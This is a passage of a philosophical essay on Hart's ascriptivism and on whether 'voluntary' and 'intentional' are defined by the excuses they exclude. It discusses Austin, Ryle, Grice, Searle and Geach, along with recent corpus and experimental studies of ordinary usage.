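Hart then turns from law to ordinary speech and asks what distinguishes an action from a movement of the body. In his example, onlookers see Smith's body come into violent contact with a woman's, and they say "Smith hit her". *Geach and Ascriptivism* (Duarte d'Almeida, 2016) lists four of the replies that Hart says might make them reconsider. The table adds the kind of defence each reply offers and whether "intentionally" and "voluntarily" still apply if the reply is true.

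| Reply | Kind of defence | Intentionally? | Voluntarily? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She got in his way while he was hammering in a nail | Excuse (accident) | No | No |
| She was about to hit him with a hammer | Justification (self-defence) | Yes | Yes, unless the danger counts as compulsion |
| A bully forced him to do it by threatening him | Excuse (duress) | Yes | Disputed |
| He is mad | Exemption | Depends on his condition | Depends on his condition |

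None of these replies changes what the onlookers saw. Smith's body still struck the woman's. Yet Hart says that they would now refuse to say "he did it", at least without qualification. He asks why they would take back their statement if it had only described the facts, which have not changed. He concludes that "Smith hit her" was a judgment that Smith was responsible, which the facts supported until the defence came to light.

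Hart calls this kind of judgment "ascription". He compares it to a judge's verdict, which he says may be good or bad but is never true or false, and to some of the things people say about property. When a father hands his son a gold watch and says "this is yours", he is normally transferring the watch, not describing it. De Boer adds that our actions are ours much as our property is, and not as our teeth are. You can see that someone is holding a lump of earth, but you can't see that he owns a field unless you know something about the rules of ownership.

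Hart admits that such words can also describe. A landowner showing visitors round his estate may say "this is mine" just to inform them. Hart says that verbs of action also have an important descriptive use, especially in the present and future tenses, and that people use them to ascribe responsibility mainly in the past tense. Duarte d'Almeida argues that Hart's essay depends little on the claim about ascription. He thinks Hart's case against defining "action" rests on defeasibility, so rejecting the idea that "he did it" is a kind of verdict does not answer that case.

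The argument from the onlookers' change of mind has a gap. When they said "Smith hit her", they may have meant that he knew he was hitting her, or was trying to, as well as that he moved. If so, learning about the nail shows them that part of their description was false, and they withdraw it as they would any other false description. To close the gap, Hart has to show that no mental element could have been part of what they were describing. He thinks none could, because the defences are too varied.

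### Whether one thing is missing each time

Hart considers the suggestion that the defences are "just so many signs of the absence" of a common psychological element. Anyone who defends this suggestion has to find a feature that is present whenever no defence applies and missing whenever one does. They must also be able to recognise the feature without checking each defence. Otherwise the feature's name would just be shorthand for the absence of any defence, as "true consent" is on Hart's account.

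Smith's four replies make this look hopeless. Knowledge isn't missing in every case, because he knew what he was doing when he hit the woman to protect himself. Choice isn't either, because he chose to hit her rather than suffer what the bully threatened. A capacity for self-control may be missing if he is mad, but it need not be missing in the other three cases. For example, a careful carpenter with good self-control can still hit someone who walks into his hammer.

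But Hart's list mixes excuses with a justification and an exemption, which makes his conclusion easier to reach than it should be. We should not expect self-defence or madness to involve the same missing mental state as an accident, so the lack of a common element across the whole list is weak evidence about "voluntary" or "intentional". A fairer test would take each word separately and look only at the pleas that defeat it.

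For "intentional", the list is quite short. De Boer's summary includes inadvertence and mistake of fact as further replies to "he hit her", and these belong with accident. If Smith was hammering without looking, he didn't know he was about to hit anyone. If he mistook the woman for someone else, he intentionally hit the person in front of him but didn't know it was her. In each case, Smith neither knew about nor aimed at the thing he says he did not do intentionally. This looks very much like a common psychological element. Hart's 1958 wording fits this, since he says that mistake or accident makes an action unintentional but does not say the same of duress or insanity.

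The pleas that may defeat "voluntary" are more varied than those that may defeat "intentional". If somebody else is moving a man's arm, he has no control over it. A man who makes a mistake has control but lacks information, and a man who gives in to a threat may have both. If none of the three acts voluntarily, it is hard to name one mental state that they all lack. Hart's premise is therefore much more plausible for "voluntary" than for "intentional".

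Even for "voluntary", however, the premise counts only against the view that the word names a single element. Someone could hold that a voluntary act requires control, knowledge and freedom from serious threats, and that each defence shows that one of these was missing. To theorists who divide the guilty mind into foresight and voluntariness, Hart replies that "voluntary" only rules out excuses. He may be right, but this does not show the same of foresight, since whether Smith expected the hammer to hit someone seems to be an ordinary fact about Smith.

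### Why the law should recognise excuses

In the 1958 essay Hart still holds that "voluntary action" is best understood as excluding the various excuses, but he does not press the point. He is responding to a determinist who thinks that scientific laws may govern all human conduct, including decisions and desires. The determinist argues that if they do, the distinction between people who have an excuse and people who do not is unimportant, whatever "voluntary" means. Hart replies by explaining what purpose the distinction serves.

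Hart goes back to contracts, his 1949 model of how a concept can depend on defences, and adds wills, gifts and marriages. He now uses them to show why people should want defences. Wills and contracts let people decide what will happen in the future and predict it with some confidence, because the courts will carry out their arrangements. That would not be much use to someone who had signed the wrong document by mistake, or whose nephew had threatened her until she left him the house. Many of the conditions that excuse a crime therefore also invalidate a will or a marriage.

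Hart suggests thinking of criminal law as a "choosing system" too. People can find out roughly what penalty they would face for breaking the law, and the law gives them reasons to obey but leaves the choice to them. If courts stopped recognising excuses, he says, people would find it far harder to predict whether they would be punished, since they could go to jail merely for colliding with someone. What happened to them would depend less on their choices. They would also suffer punishment without having had the satisfaction of doing what they wanted.

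Hart prefers this explanation to two others. Jerome Hall, an American writer on criminal law, held that courts consider the defendant's mind because only people who voluntarily did something morally wrong should be punished. Hart replies that many crimes, such as violating a state monopoly on road transport, are not wrong apart from being illegal, yet it can still be unfair to punish someone who committed them by accident. Excuses are valuable even under repressive laws, because they at least limit punishment to people who knowingly did what the laws forbid.

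Jeremy Bentham, the utilitarian philosopher, held that punishing people who have excuses is pointless because the threat of punishment could not have influenced them. Hart agrees that it may be useless to threaten a man who does not know what he is doing, but denies that punishing him must therefore be useless. It might deter other people, including those who would otherwise commit crimes in the hope of faking an excuse. If preventing crime were all that mattered, there might be a good case for abolishing excuses. Hart thinks we should keep them even if they make the law's threats less effective, because they protect individuals against the claims of society. He does not think the same arguments would defend moral responsibility against a determinist.

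This defence of excuses is hard to reconcile with Hart's more extreme claims of 1949. He now says that a transaction made under mistake, undue influence or coercion "will not represent a real choice". If "real choice" meant only the absence of these defences, it could not explain why courts should admit them. The explanation would just be that the defences protect people from the conditions the defences cover. So Hart needs an idea of choice that he can explain without listing the defences.

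That idea need not be a single mental state. Someone may fail to get what she would have chosen because she lacked information, because another person's influence kept her from thinking calmly, or because somebody imposed his own choice on her. Hart can therefore still say that the excuses are psychologically varied, but not that they have nothing in common except being on the list.

Hart's examples of how the list of excuses might grow also concern a person's capacity or choice. He says that disagreements over which conditions should excuse are usually about what limits people's capacity to control their behaviour, and that opinions have changed as people have learned more about the mind. Most people, he thinks, now accept that someone may control his muscles and know what he is doing but still be unable to resist an urge. Hart also considers a starving man whose hunger "forces" him to steal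 and whom the existing excuses do not help. He allows that legislators might have to add extreme economic need to the list. The list therefore remains open, but the reason for adding to it is that hunger has left the man too little choice.

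## Austin on words that work by exclusion

Hart's case against a single mental element rested on the variety of excuses. J. L. Austin, who taught a class with him soon after the Second World War, studied that variety word by word. In *A Plea for Excuses*, a 1956 lecture collected in his *Philosophical Papers* (1961), Austin suggested using a dictionary, the law and psychology to gather the expressions people use to excuse themselves, and then imagining situations in enough detail to see which expression fits. He thought that ordinary words preserve distinctions that many generations have found worth drawing, but he called ordinary language the first word on a subject, not the last.

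### Acts that need no adverb

Austin holds that an adverb such as "intentionally" or "voluntarily" is in order only if the person did the thing in some special way or in special circumstances. The verb alone covers the standard case, hence his slogan "no modification without aberration". If a man sits down in his chair in the usual way, neither threatened nor in a daze, it will not do to say either that he sat down intentionally or that he did not do so intentionally. Likewise, someone who yawns alone at bedtime yawns neither voluntarily nor involuntarily. Austin allows that the verb "murder" may be an exception.

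If so, it is a mistake to ask of every act whether it was voluntary or involuntary. It is also a mistake to treat the two words as simple opposites. People join the army or make gifts voluntarily, and they hiccup or make small gestures involuntarily, but it is hard to find one verb that goes naturally with both adverbs. In Austin's example, a man might break a cup voluntarily to make himself poorer, or involuntarily because his arm jerked, but these are very different acts that share a description. The opposite of "voluntarily" is something like "under constraint", which covers duress, obligation and influence, while the opposite of "involuntarily" is more like "deliberately" or "on purpose".

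Some of Austin's best evidence is that English speakers hardly use the word "advertently". A walker crushes a snail inadvertently if he was not paying close enough attention to his steps to avoid it. Austin thinks "advertently" has no matching use because the acts people do not do inadvertently have nothing in common. A walker who did not crush the snail inadvertently may have noticed it and trodden on it anyway, or he may have trodden on it absent-mindedly. "Not inadvertently" rules out one excuse without specifying which of these happened.

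"Voluntarily" may work in the same way, but the snail example cannot show that it does. People do use "voluntarily", so it may have positive content that "advertently" lacks.

### Different ways of going wrong

Austin's best-known example is in a footnote. Two neighbours each keep a donkey in the same field. One of them takes a dislike to his own, shoots what he takes to be that donkey, and finds he has killed his neighbour's. In a second version he aims at the right donkey, but the animals move as he fires and he hits the wrong one. Austin asks what the man should say on his neighbour's doorstep, and leaves the reader to answer. Most readers say that he shot the donkey by mistake in the first version and by accident in the second. In the first he hit the donkey he aimed at but had confused it with his own, while in the second he picked the right donkey and something unforeseen spoiled the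 shot.

Hansen and Chemla (2015), in *Linguistic experiments and ordinary language philosophy*, noticed a possible flaw in Austin's question. In both versions, the answer people tend to give is the one he lists last. They therefore gave each participant only one of the stories and varied the order of the answers. People still chose "by mistake" and "by accident" as expected, so the distinction seems to be part of ordinary English, not just Austin's own usage.

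The distinction between accident and mistake makes no difference to "intentionally", however. As in Hart's example of Smith, either one rules the word out, because the man neither foresaw the result nor aimed at it.

Courts sometimes blur the distinctions between mistake, inadvertence and accident. In *Regina v. Finney*, a manslaughter case from 1874, Finney, an asylum attendant, had told a patient to get out of the bath. Distracted by a new colleague's question, he reached down to run clean water, turned on the hot tap and scalded the patient to death. He said that he had "made a mistake in the tap". The judge told the jury that Finney was not liable if they thought he had been inadvertent but not culpable, which was "properly termed an accident", and they acquitted him.

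Austin thinks Finney described what happened better than the judge did. Finney made a mistake, because he turned on the wrong tap. He would have turned on the hot tap inadvertently if he had knocked it while reaching for the cold one. An excuse can also fit one description of an act but not another. Finney turned on the hot tap by mistake, but he did not scald the patient by mistake, as he would have if he had meant to scald someone else.

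Austin compares acting to machinery with several departments. A person takes in information, appreciates the situation, makes a plan, decides and carries out the decision, and each department can break down in its own way. Clumsiness affects the carrying out. Thoughtlessness is often a failure to appreciate the situation despite knowing the facts. Austin hoped to use these breakdowns to classify actions and understand how normal ones work.

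This brings Austin closer to the element view than his reputation suggests. If an excuse identifies the department that failed, then the departments presumably worked in an act that needs no excuse, and somebody could describe them without mentioning excuses. He can accept this and still deny that "voluntarily" names any of them.

### "Intentionally", "deliberately" and "on purpose"

"Intentionally", "deliberately" and "on purpose" usually make an accusation worse, and in many cases any of them would do. Austin tried to distinguish them in a 1958 lecture, published after his death as *Three ways of spilling ink* (1966). In one of his cases, an official in India is hurrying to put down a riot when he finds a child's new go-cart in the drive. He realises that he could stop and move it, but decides that he must push on and drives over it. Austin says that the official did this deliberately but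 not intentionally, because crushing the go-cart was incidental to everything he intended to do. Austin adds that the official did not do it unintentionally either.

*A Plea for Excuses* describes the reverse case. Two people are walking along a cliff when one feels a sudden impulse to push the other over, and does so. Austin says the push is intentional, and may even have involved a little ruse, but is not deliberate because the pusher never stopped to ask himself whether to do it. The official did ask himself that, however briefly.

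Austin also says that an act can be intentional without being deliberate, "still less on purpose", but he does not explain the last phrase. Perhaps he thought that "on purpose" implies some further purpose, and that the person on the cliff had none. But many English speakers would surely say that this person pushed his companion on purpose, so this part of the distinction is less convincing.

Austin's cases can support either view of the three words. On an exclusion view, "deliberately" rules out acting on impulse, "intentionally" rules out doing something incidentally or by accident, and "on purpose" rules out doing it for no particular reason. But Austin explains "intentionally" by what the agent intended, and "deliberately" by the agent's having considered whether to act. We can understand what it is to consider this without listing the ways people fail to do it. So on his own account,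 the words look more like three positive notions, each of which can be absent in a different way.

His account may not fit ordinary usage, though. Hansen and Chemla gave people the go-cart story with Austin's commentary, with a commentary arguing for the opposite conclusion, or with no commentary. People who read a commentary agreed with it, while those who read the story alone showed no preference between "intentionally" and "deliberately". The two words could still differ in meaning, since other cases may separate them even if this one doesn't. But the results suggest that Austin was persuading his readers as well as reporting how people speak. Crushing the go-cart is also a side effect, and there may be no settled answer to whether people bring about side effects intentionally.

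### Excluders

Austin explicitly gives an exclusion account of "freely", at least as philosophers use it. To say that someone acted freely, he writes, is only to say that they did not act unfreely in one or another of many different ways, such as under duress. It follows that freedom is not a characteristic of actions. He compares "free" with "real", which people also use only to reject a suggestion that something is not real.

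In *Sense and Sensibilia*, his posthumous book on perception, Austin says that with "real" the negative use "wears the trousers". To understand the claim that something is real, we have to know how it might fail to be real. A real duck might be one that isn't a decoy, or one that isn't a toy. A real diamond is one that isn't glass. The duck and the diamond don't need to share a quality of realness.

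Roland Hall's *Excluders* (1959) gave such words their name. An excluder is a word whose meaning on a given occasion comes from what it rules out there. This differs from the open list of exclusions that Hart's account suggests. If "voluntary" means that none of the excuses holds, anyone who calls an act voluntary denies all of them at once. If it is an excluder, the speaker denies only the ones in question. An officer who says that a recruit joined up voluntarily means that nobody conscripted him, and makes no claim about whether the recruit misread the terms of his pension.

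In actual use, "voluntary" can be contrasted with very different things, some of which have nothing to do with threats. Zahorec, Bishop and colleagues, in *Linguistic Corpora and Ordinary Language*, randomly sampled 100 uses of the word from a large collection of late twentieth-century British texts. In "the voluntary sector", it describes organisations that neither seek profit nor belong to the government. In a medical report, it describes a muscle contraction that patients achieved, presumably as opposed to a reflex.

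A word can rule out different things on different occasions and still name one feature. "Tall" excludes one range of heights for a jockey and another for a basketball player, yet it is always about height. Someone who holds the element view can likewise say that "voluntary" is always about choice. This seems right for the recruit and the patient, but less plausible for the voluntary sector, unless that name goes back to people who chose to give their time.

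### Ryle on faults

Gilbert Ryle proposed a narrower rule than Austin's. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he said that people ordinarily apply "voluntary" and "involuntary" to actions that ought not to be done, and ask whether an act was voluntary only when it seems to have been someone's fault. He thought philosophers become confused when they extend the words to correct or admirable actions.

White (1967), in *Mentioning the Unmentionable*, explains Ryle's reason without endorsing it. For Ryle, a voluntary laugh is one the person could have helped. Being unable to help something involves lacking the skill to avoid it, or trying to avoid it and failing. A boy who tries to get a sum right and succeeds is not trying to avoid getting it right, so it makes no sense to ask whether he could have helped it.

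Even if people raise the question only about faults, that gives little support to the exclusion view. A word might come up only when someone is in trouble and still name something in that person. "Could have helped it," for example, seems to attribute an ability to the agent.

Ryle's rule also seems to conflict with Austin's examples, since there is usually nothing wrong with making a gift. Benson Mates pointed this out in 1958 and asked what hope there was of agreement about usage if two Oxford professors could not agree. Zahorec and colleagues think Mates was careless, because Ryle made his claim about the adjectives, while Austin was discussing the adverbs. Ryle himself also contrasts volunteer soldiers with conscripts a few pages later.

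Ryle's claim is poorly supported even as a claim about the adjectives. For each extract, the five researchers judged whether the word described an action and, if so, whether the writer implied that the person should not have done it or was at fault for something. They judged that 53 of the 100 uses of "voluntary" did not describe actions. None of the other 47 suggested wrongdoing or fault to most of the researchers. One extract praises a woman for her six years of voluntary work with a pet therapy scheme. "Involuntary" fits the claim slightly better. It described an action in 75 extracts, and in 11 of these most of the researchers found both wrongdoing and fault, though five of the 11 used the phrase "involuntary manslaughter".

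The researchers judged extracts for their own study, and their agreement with one another was only fair to moderate. Usage may also have changed since 1949. Even so, the results are too lopsided for Ryle's rule about "voluntary" to describe recent English well. They fit Austin's rule better, because he requires only that something about the act be out of the ordinary. The pet therapy volunteer did nothing wrong, but most people expect to be paid for work.

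### Odd but true

Paul Grice and John Searle challenged the inference from what people would say to what their words mean. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin* (2012), Grice's central idea is that a remark can be inappropriate for reasons other than the meaning of its words, because speakers also try to cooperate with the people they are talking to. In *Assertion and Aberration* (1966), Searle used a similar idea against Austin, separately from his objection about speech acts. As White describes the argument, an assertion is pointless unless there is some reason to think it might be false or that someone might suppose it false. It would be odd to announce that a normally sober president is sober today, but the announcement would still be true. Its oddness does not show that "sober" applies only to people who drink.

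Suppose a woman describing a public meeting says, "Tom came in, sat down voluntarily and took out his notebook." Her listener is puzzled and asks whether somebody had tried to make him sit.

Austin would explain this by saying that "voluntarily" does not belong in the sentence. Tom sat down in the normal way, so he sat down neither voluntarily nor involuntarily. The listener assumes the speaker knows how to use the word, and so looks for some constraint that would justify using it.

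According to the explanation Grice and Searle favour, it is true that Tom sat down voluntarily. The listener assumes that the speaker had a reason for saying so, and infers that there must have been some doubt about it. The suggestion of a threat comes from the speaker's decision to mention the fact, not from the meaning of "voluntarily".

Both explanations predict that the listener will be puzzled, so the puzzlement does not favour either. But suppose that the next day a man complains that a steward pushed him into his chair at the meeting. The police ask Tom whether he sat down voluntarily, and he says yes. The complaint turns out to be a lie. Tom's answer was surely true, although he had sat down in the usual way. This favours Grice and Searle, because if "voluntarily" did not apply to his act on the evening of the meeting, it is hard to see how a false complaint made the next day could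 make it apply.

### The best reply for Austin

White replies that Searle has confused two ways a remark can be odd. It may not be worth making, or it may use a concept that does not apply. Searle's explanation fits "sober", because a man who has not been drinking is sober whether or not anyone doubts it. But "sobered up" fits Austin's explanation. It is not true that the man has sobered up, because nobody can sober up without first having been drunk, and White thinks it is not true that he has not sobered up either.

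White argues that many adverbs resemble "sobered up". If he tells his secretary in the ordinary course of a day that he has a committee meeting, his remark is neither tactful nor tactless. It might be tactless if he had just told her off for forgetting to remind him of meetings. A reader can look up from his book automatically when he hears a noise at the door, but if nothing has happened, the question of whether he looked up automatically doesn't arise. These examples are persuasive, because nobody would say that the remark to the secretary was tactful all along but not worth describing that way.

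The question is whether "voluntarily" and "intentionally" belong with them. White lists intention among the concepts that apply to an act only in some circumstances, but he does not work through an example of it as he does for tact. One test is to add a clause that denies the special circumstances. "He has sobered up, though he was never drunk" hardly makes sense. "Tom sat down voluntarily, though nobody had tried to make him" is laboured but easy to understand. By this test, "voluntarily" is more like "sober" than "sobered up".

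The answer may differ for another sense of "voluntary". A man who stays behind to stack the chairs after a meeting does it voluntarily if it needed doing and nobody had told him to. It would be strange to say that he volunteers when he pulls out a chair for himself at home, and this does not seem to be only because everyone already knows it. Aybton, in *Speech-Acts and Convention*, argues that "voluntary" is difficult partly because people use it to draw two distinctions, one with the non-voluntary and another with the involuntary. Zahorec and colleagues found that some typically philosophical uses are closest to a narrow physiological sense, which sorts movements of the body. In that sense, sitting down is voluntary and a hiccup is not, whatever anyone suspects.

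Austin's defenders also say that he knew the difference between a false remark and an inappropriate one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point, and it is fair to much of his work. In *A Plea for Excuses*, however, his wording is less careful. He says that an adverb is not "called for, or even in order", and gives "the natural economy of language" as the reason. That could easily be Grice's explanation, since an economical speaker leaves out what everyone already assumes. Aybton finds both a strong and a weak reading of Austin's position, and concludes that no single principle covers all the adverbs Austin grouped together. He also thinks Searle's attack fails, partly because Searle was too quick to accuse Austin of a faulty method.

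### If the objection succeeds

Even if Grice and Searle are right about "voluntarily" and "intentionally", Austin's work on the variety of excuses would be unaffected, because none of it depends on when an adverb sounds odd. Shooting the wrong donkey by mistake would still differ from shooting it by accident, and Finney's mistake would still not be inadvertence.

The objection weakens the inference from this variety, and from the way people talk, to a claim about meaning. People may say "voluntarily" only when there is some suggestion to reject, but they would talk the same way if the word named a positive feature of almost every act, since they seldom mention what their listeners take for granted.

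Hyman's definition of "voluntarily" consists entirely of exclusions, yet it makes it true that Tom sat down voluntarily, however odd it is to say so. Grice and Searle's objection therefore does not show that the word names something in the agent. It counts most against the idea that "voluntarily" is an excluder, whose meaning depends on what is in question at the time. Someone who defends a fixed list of exclusions can accept everything that Grice and Searle say about Tom.

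## Objections to Hart and the replies

Hart's 1949 essay makes two claims, which his critics attacked separately. The first is that people who say "he did it" are mainly ascribing responsibility, not describing anything. The second is that the concept of action is defeasible, so nobody can define it by necessary and sufficient conditions. Only the second claim bears directly on the exclusion view, but most of the early criticism concerned the first, and Hart disowned the whole essay in response.

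### Geach against ascription

The logician Peter Geach coined the name "ascriptivism" for the view, which he attributed to "some Oxford philosophers" without mentioning Hart. Geach (1960), in *Ascriptivism*, agreed with them that nobody can identify a bare act of will behind each voluntary movement. He also saw the appeal of their view that calling an act voluntary does not describe it, because calling it voluntary then cannot conflict with a scientific description of how it came about. But he thought the view was false, for three reasons.

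Geach's first argument is that most voluntary acts raise no question of blame. A woman who butters her toast does it on purpose, but it would be absurdly solemn to talk of imputing the buttering to her or excusing her for it. Geach thought that only badly chosen examples could make anyone think otherwise. George Pitcher made the same complaint in 1960. Duarte d'Almeida reports his objection that a man hitting a woman is a wrongful act, or at least looks like one, and so is a misleading model for action in general. Duarte d'Almeida also lists more than a dozen other writers who repeat or develop this criticism, the earliest in 1951, and includes Joel Feinberg (1965) among them.

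A defender of Hart could reply that responsibility need not involve blame. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, thinks both men overemphasized blame, and describes a more basic kind of responsibility, the ability to explain oneself by giving reasons. We can ask the woman why she is buttering her toast without suggesting that she shouldn't. If "she did it" meant only that she could answer such a question, it would apply to harmless acts too.

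But a person can act without being responsible for the action. Gardner imagines a man with a compulsion who has checked twenty times that his door is locked and keeps going back to check. Going back is his own action, yet Gardner denies that he is responsible for it even in the basic sense, because no fact he could mention was his reason for going. So someone who says "he went back to the door" need not be holding him answerable for it.

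Geach's second argument is a story about a community that punishes even accidental killing with death. A man falls out of a coconut palm and breaks a bystander's neck, and the dead man's brother demands the killer's life. The chief tells the killer to stand under the tree and invites the brother to climb up, fall off and break the killer's neck. The brother declines. Geach says this shows that the brother knows the difference between falling on someone voluntarily and just having it happen, although he may still think the killer deserves to die.

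An ascriptivist might answer that "voluntarily" ascribes a special kind of responsibility, beyond liability to punishment. But the brother's moral code treats both killings alike, so it has no special kind for the word to ascribe. If he can still tell the killings apart, he is not doing so by how much responsibility each carries. Geach's story is only an illustration, not a study of a real community, but it is easy to believe that people could think this way. The story doesn't count against the exclusion view, however, because the brother may understand "voluntarily" to mean only that the fall was not an accident.

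The third argument has been the most influential. Suppose that the host at the dinner table reasons as follows:

1. If she spilled the wine on purpose, she owes me a new carpet.
2. She spilled the wine on purpose.
3. Therefore, she owes me a new carpet.

The host can accept the first premise before he has made up his mind about the guest, and in saying it he accuses her of nothing. Yet the argument is plainly valid, which it would not be if "on purpose" changed meaning between the premises. So the meaning of "on purpose" cannot consist in the act of ascribing responsibility, which the host performs at most in the second premise.

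Geach puts this as a distinction between calling a thing P and predicating P of it. The host predicates "on purpose" of the spill in both premises but calls it that only in the second. Geach develops the argument for "true" and "bad", which other philosophers had explained as ways of confirming a statement and condemning an act, and extends it by analogy to "on purpose" and "intentional". He also thinks such theories are suspiciously easy to invent. To show this, he makes up one in which calling people happy performs a special act of "macarizing" them rather than describing their condition.

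### What Hart took back

Hart left the essay out of *Punishment and Responsibility*, his 1968 collection of papers. He explained that its main contentions no longer seemed to him defensible and that the recent criticisms of it were justified (quoted in Ogleznev 2018, *The Frege–Geach Problem, Modus Ponens, and Legal Language*). He cited the papers by Geach and Pitcher. Twenty years later he told an interviewer that the essay contained some useful and true things, but that its central mistake was to treat the statement that someone has done something as an ascription rather than a description.

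Ogleznev thinks these remarks are too brief to show exactly what Hart rejected. In the interview, Hart seems to give up ascription in particular, but his 1968 phrase "main contentions" sounds broader. Gardner thinks the retraction was too hasty, and cites the essay for its account of defeasibility.

Duarte d'Almeida argues that Geach gave Hart no reason to retract his main claim. He separates three things that Hart believed:

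- When people say "he did it", they are typically ascribing responsibility.
- Nobody can give the meaning of "he did it" by necessary and sufficient conditions.
- The claim about meaning follows from the claim about what people typically do with the words.

Geach's point about "if" clauses refutes only the inference from how people use "he did it" to what it means. Geach could accept that people typically ascribe responsibility when they say "he did it", because that is an observation about how they talk. Hart did not need the inference, because he argued separately for his claim about meaning, on the ground that the concept of action is defeasible.

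The comparison with contract supports this reading. Hart says that "contract" also has no definition by necessary and sufficient conditions, but he never bases this on a special speech act that people perform with the word. Since he models his account of action on his account of contract, the argument should be the same for both. "Contract" can also be used normally in an "if" clause. Someone who says "if the patient has a contract with the doctor, he owes her £200" does not decide whether there is a contract, and fraud could still defeat it.

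Kotsoglou (2017), in *The Syntax of Legal Exceptions*, instead reads Hart as holding that a judge who says "there is a contract" is performing an act, which may lead to an award of damages, rather than reporting a fact. This fits Hart's remark that verdicts are never true or false. But Hart's point about the word "unless" would hold equally well if verdicts were ordinary statements, so Duarte d'Almeida seems right that the argument from defeasibility can stand without the claim about speech acts.

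He also points out that Hart mistakenly treats "this concept is not descriptive" and "this concept has no necessary and sufficient conditions" as the same claim. "Bald" describes people's heads, even though nobody can say how many hairs it takes not to be bald. So even if defeasibility did show that "he did it" has no definition, the sentence could still describe what happened.

### Attempts to revive ascription

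Some philosophers have tried to rescue ascription itself. Ring, in *Meaning and Deeds*, starts by dropping the claim that ascriptions are neither true nor false. He thinks the original ascriptivists were misled by "I promise", which makes a promise and has no truth value. But describing is also an act, and descriptions are true or false. Ogleznev makes a similar point about Hart's examples. A man who says "this car is mine" is claiming a right, and what he says is false if the car belongs to someone else.

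This change lets the host's second premise be true, but Ring still has to explain how a word can keep its meaning in a clause where nobody performs the act. He borrows his answer from John Searle, who had published an objection much like Geach's. Searle said that someone who begins a sentence with "if he promises" is supposing that the man performs the act people perform by saying "I promise". Ring replies that, likewise, someone who says "if the cake is good" is supposing the act of commending it, which people perform by saying "that is good".

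Searle objected that "if this is good, we ought to buy it" does not mean the same as "if I commend this, we ought to buy it". Ring agrees, but says "I commend this" was never the right paraphrase of "this is good", because someone who calls a thing good draws attention to the thing and not to their own response to it.

Ring works out his argument for the word "good" and takes no position on other words. The argument is hard to extend to "on purpose". When the host says "if she spilled it on purpose", he is supposing something about the guest at the moment the glass went over, which could be true even if nobody ever accused her. If he said "if she promised", by contrast, he would be supposing an act of speech.

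Ring also observes that Geach and Searle attack only the end of the ascriptivists' argument. Ascriptivists begin by denying that a word names a property. They infer that people who use it are not describing anything, then that they must be doing something else, and finally that this act is part of the word's meaning. Someone with an exclusion view of "voluntarily" can accept that the word names no positive feature without drawing any of these inferences. For such a person, "if she spilled it voluntarily" means "if she spilled it and none of the excuses applied". The words mean the same in both premises of the host's argument, so the argument is valid, and Geach's point about "if" clauses does not count against the exclusion view.

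An argument that uses an excluder such as "voluntarily" equivocates if the word rules out threats in one premise and accidents in the other. But the meaning of "tall" can shift in the same way when it is applied to jockeys and then to basketball players, and nobody concludes that "tall" cannot be used in arguments.

Ralf Stoecker's *Action and Responsibility: A Second Look at Ascriptivism* (2007) belongs to a different kind of revival. Duarte d'Almeida groups it with accounts that treat responsibility, in some carefully defined sense, as explanatorily more basic than action. Katarzyna Paprzycka calls such accounts "responsibilist". These accounts concern what makes something an action, whereas Geach's target was a theory of what speakers do when they mention one. They therefore have no special difficulty with "if" clauses, since "if she is responsible for the spill" makes sense. They do have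 to explain responsibility without relying on the idea of action, and to find a sense of it that covers the man who keeps checking his door. If they succeeded, the result would not be an exclusion view, because being responsible is a positive status.

### The conversion objection

The main objection to Hart's claim about defeasibility is that anyone can turn a rule with exceptions into an ordinary definition. Suppose that when Smith's arm strikes a woman, he has hit her intentionally unless it was an accident, he mistook her for a punchbag, or somebody else moved his arm. Let S stand for "his arm struck her", and D1, D2 and D3 for accident, mistake and force. Then the rule comes to this:

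Smith hit her intentionally if and only if S, and not D1, and not D2, and not D3.

This works because denying "D1 or D2 or D3" is the same as denying each of them. Once S holds, there are eight combinations of the three defeating conditions, and both the rule with "unless" and the definition count the blow as intentional in just one, where none of the three holds. S and the absence of each defeating condition are each necessary, and together they are sufficient.

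Logicians often read "A unless B" as meaning only "if not B, then A", which leaves open whether A holds when B is true. On that reading, the conditions would be sufficient but not necessary. Hart cannot rely on this reading, because he thinks that an accident defeats the claim that Smith did it.

Duarte d'Almeida discusses the objection at length in *Allowing for Exceptions* (2015), a book on defences in law. The book's reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* calls it the common view and says that he held it himself. Lawmakers could forbid everyone to drive above 60 miles an hour unless they are ill and on the way to hospital, or they could forbid it to everyone who is not both ill and on the way to hospital. On the common view, the choice between these is a matter of drafting and of no philosophical interest.

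If the objection succeeds, it refutes Hart's claim that a defeasible concept cannot have necessary and sufficient conditions, but not the exclusion view. The definition of "intentionally" produced by the conversion consists of a bodily movement and three exclusions. It mentions Smith's state of mind only to rule out a mistake, and names no mental state that he must have had. Hyman's definition of "voluntary" has the same form.

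### Whether the list can be finished

Turning the list of excuses into a definition of "voluntary" requires a complete list, and Hart can reply that nobody could ever write one. His own example of a possible addition was extreme economic need, which could excuse a starving man who steals.

Such an addition can be understood in two ways. On the first, the legislators change the law, so that hunger is an excuse from the day they vote. There was then one finite list before the vote and another after it, and the conversion works for each. This case fits Duarte d'Almeida's remark, which Kotsoglou quotes, that a change in the conditions of validity affects which contracts count as valid but not what "valid contract" means.

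Alternatively, the legislators may be recognising that starving people never stole voluntarily, even before hunger was on the list. Then something other than the list made this true. If the reason is that hunger left them too little choice, a definition of "voluntary" could mention lack of choice directly and would not need the list.

The best reply for Hart is that people extend the list by comparing cases, without any formula. Hunger is like a threat in some ways, and a threat is like a push in others, but the three may share no single feature. A definition could then be complete only if it ended with "and nothing else of that kind applies", which would be correct, but nobody could learn from it what belongs to the kind. This would save a modest version of Hart's claim, that nobody can give a useful definition. But he would need to show that no single feature, such as lack of choice, explains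 the resemblances.

By 1961, when he published *The Concept of Law*, Hart accepted that a rule could still be a rule even if nobody could specify all its exceptions in advance. A reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* connects this with Friedrich Waismann's idea of "open texture", that even the most precise language may turn out vague when something unforeseen happens. Some legal theorists, including Richard Posner and Richard Tur, think judges can always add exceptions. The reviewer thinks this is true only of some legal systems at some times.

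Open texture is doubtful support for Hart in any case, because it affects words of every kind. Kotsoglou goes further and says that Hart, under Wittgenstein's influence, rejected the search for necessary and sufficient conditions for concepts in general. He notes, though, that Hart himself uses the phrase "necessary and sufficient conditions" in *The Concept of Law*, about the existence of a legal system. If Kotsoglou's interpretation is right, the conversion objection misses Hart's point. But anyone who thinks defeasibility sets "action" apart would also miss it, since "chair" would lack a definition too.

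### Whether the items need anything in common

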